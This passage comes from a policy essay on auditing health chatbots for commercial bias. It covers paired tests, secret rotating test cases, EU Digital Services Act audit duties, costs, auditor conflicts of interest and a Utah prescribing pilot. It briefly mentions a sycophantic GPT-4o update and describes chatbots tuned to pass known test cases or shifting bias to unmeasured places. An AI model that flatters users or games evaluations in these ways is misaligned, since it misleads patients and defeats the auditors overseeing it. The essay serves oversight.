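With the company's help, the auditor could also create the missing version by having engineers repeat the last stage of training without the commercial reward, perhaps on a smaller model to save money. The auditor would then compare the two versions. OpenAI could have used the same method to measure how much users' ratings contributed to the sycophancy of the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

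### Tuning to the test, trade secrets and privacy

A company could train its chatbot to do well on known test cases. The auditor should therefore publish the method but keep the current cases secret, replace them regularly, and send some from ordinary accounts. Secrecy makes it harder for other researchers to check the audit, so a reasonable compromise would be to publish each set of cases after retiring it.

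The company could also move the skew somewhere the audit does not measure, such as the order of the options or the booking button below them. Comparing the audit's results with totals from real conversations would help. If the chatbot recommended its owner's clinic in 10% of test answers but 25% of real answers to similar questions, the auditor should investigate.

Companies can fairly object that system prompts and training methods are valuable to competitors, and that publishing safety instructions could help people evade them. But an auditor can inspect these under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the findings. Keeping contracts entirely secret is harder to justify, because the public has an interest in knowing who pays for medical advice.

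The paired tests raise fewer privacy concerns because they use invented patients. Checking real conversations is more intrusive, so the auditor could run approved software on the company's own computers and take away only totals, such as the number of users the chatbot sent to each clinic.

### Who would audit, and who would pay

The 4,120 answers would cost $206 at a hypothetical five cents each. Writing the 103 cases would cost $41,200 if each took $400 of doctors' time. A university or consumer group could afford both, but it could not force a company to open its records.

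Regulators can do that, and the European Union already has a suitable mechanism. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. It was the first AI chatbot to receive this designation, according to Hajdari (2026), in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. The strictest duties, which apply from January 2027, include assessing risks to public health, publishing a repository of ads and giving approved researchers access to data. Article 37 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, also requires the company to pay for an independent audit every year.

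The European Commission's audit rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), would support most of this design. Companies must give auditors access to necessary data, staff and test environments. Auditors should test algorithmic systems, in simulations or on the live product, and justify their sample sizes. Under the regulation's timetable, OpenAI's first audit report would be due around January 2028.

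ChatGPT's DSA designation may not cover most health conversations, however, because it rests on the chatbot's search function (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ordinary chat could count as a related system whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not settled this. OpenAI also generally approves health advertisers only in the United States, so a European auditor might find few live health ads to test.

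Early audits under the Act give another reason for caution. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The auditors relied on techniques from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents and interviewing managers. The paper recommends testing the systems with simulated users, and cites research on accounts that had never commented on anything. TikTok's explanation for 34% of the videos it showed these accounts was that the user had commented on similar ones. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also criticises auditors' reluctance to assess wider risks to society.

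An auditor that depends on the company it audits for its next contract also has a conflict of interest, much like a telehealth clinic that depends on a drugmaker. A regulator could reduce this conflict by charging companies a fee for the audit, choosing the auditor itself and changing auditors every few years.

The United States does not require equivalent audits of health chatbots. Liu and Liu propose certifying them according to what they can do, with accredited outside auditors and regular checks after release. Under their proposal, a company whose chatbot gives medication advice could not avoid certification by calling it a wellness tool. Magaziner's disclosure bill would give companies a reason to run paired tests themselves.

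Utah could act sooner, because it already signs an agreement with each company in its prescribing pilots. The state could keep a secret set of invented renewal requests and submit them to Doctronic's AI after every update. If the AI began approving requests it had previously sent to a doctor, the state could ask Doctronic what had changed before allowing doctors to check fewer renewals.
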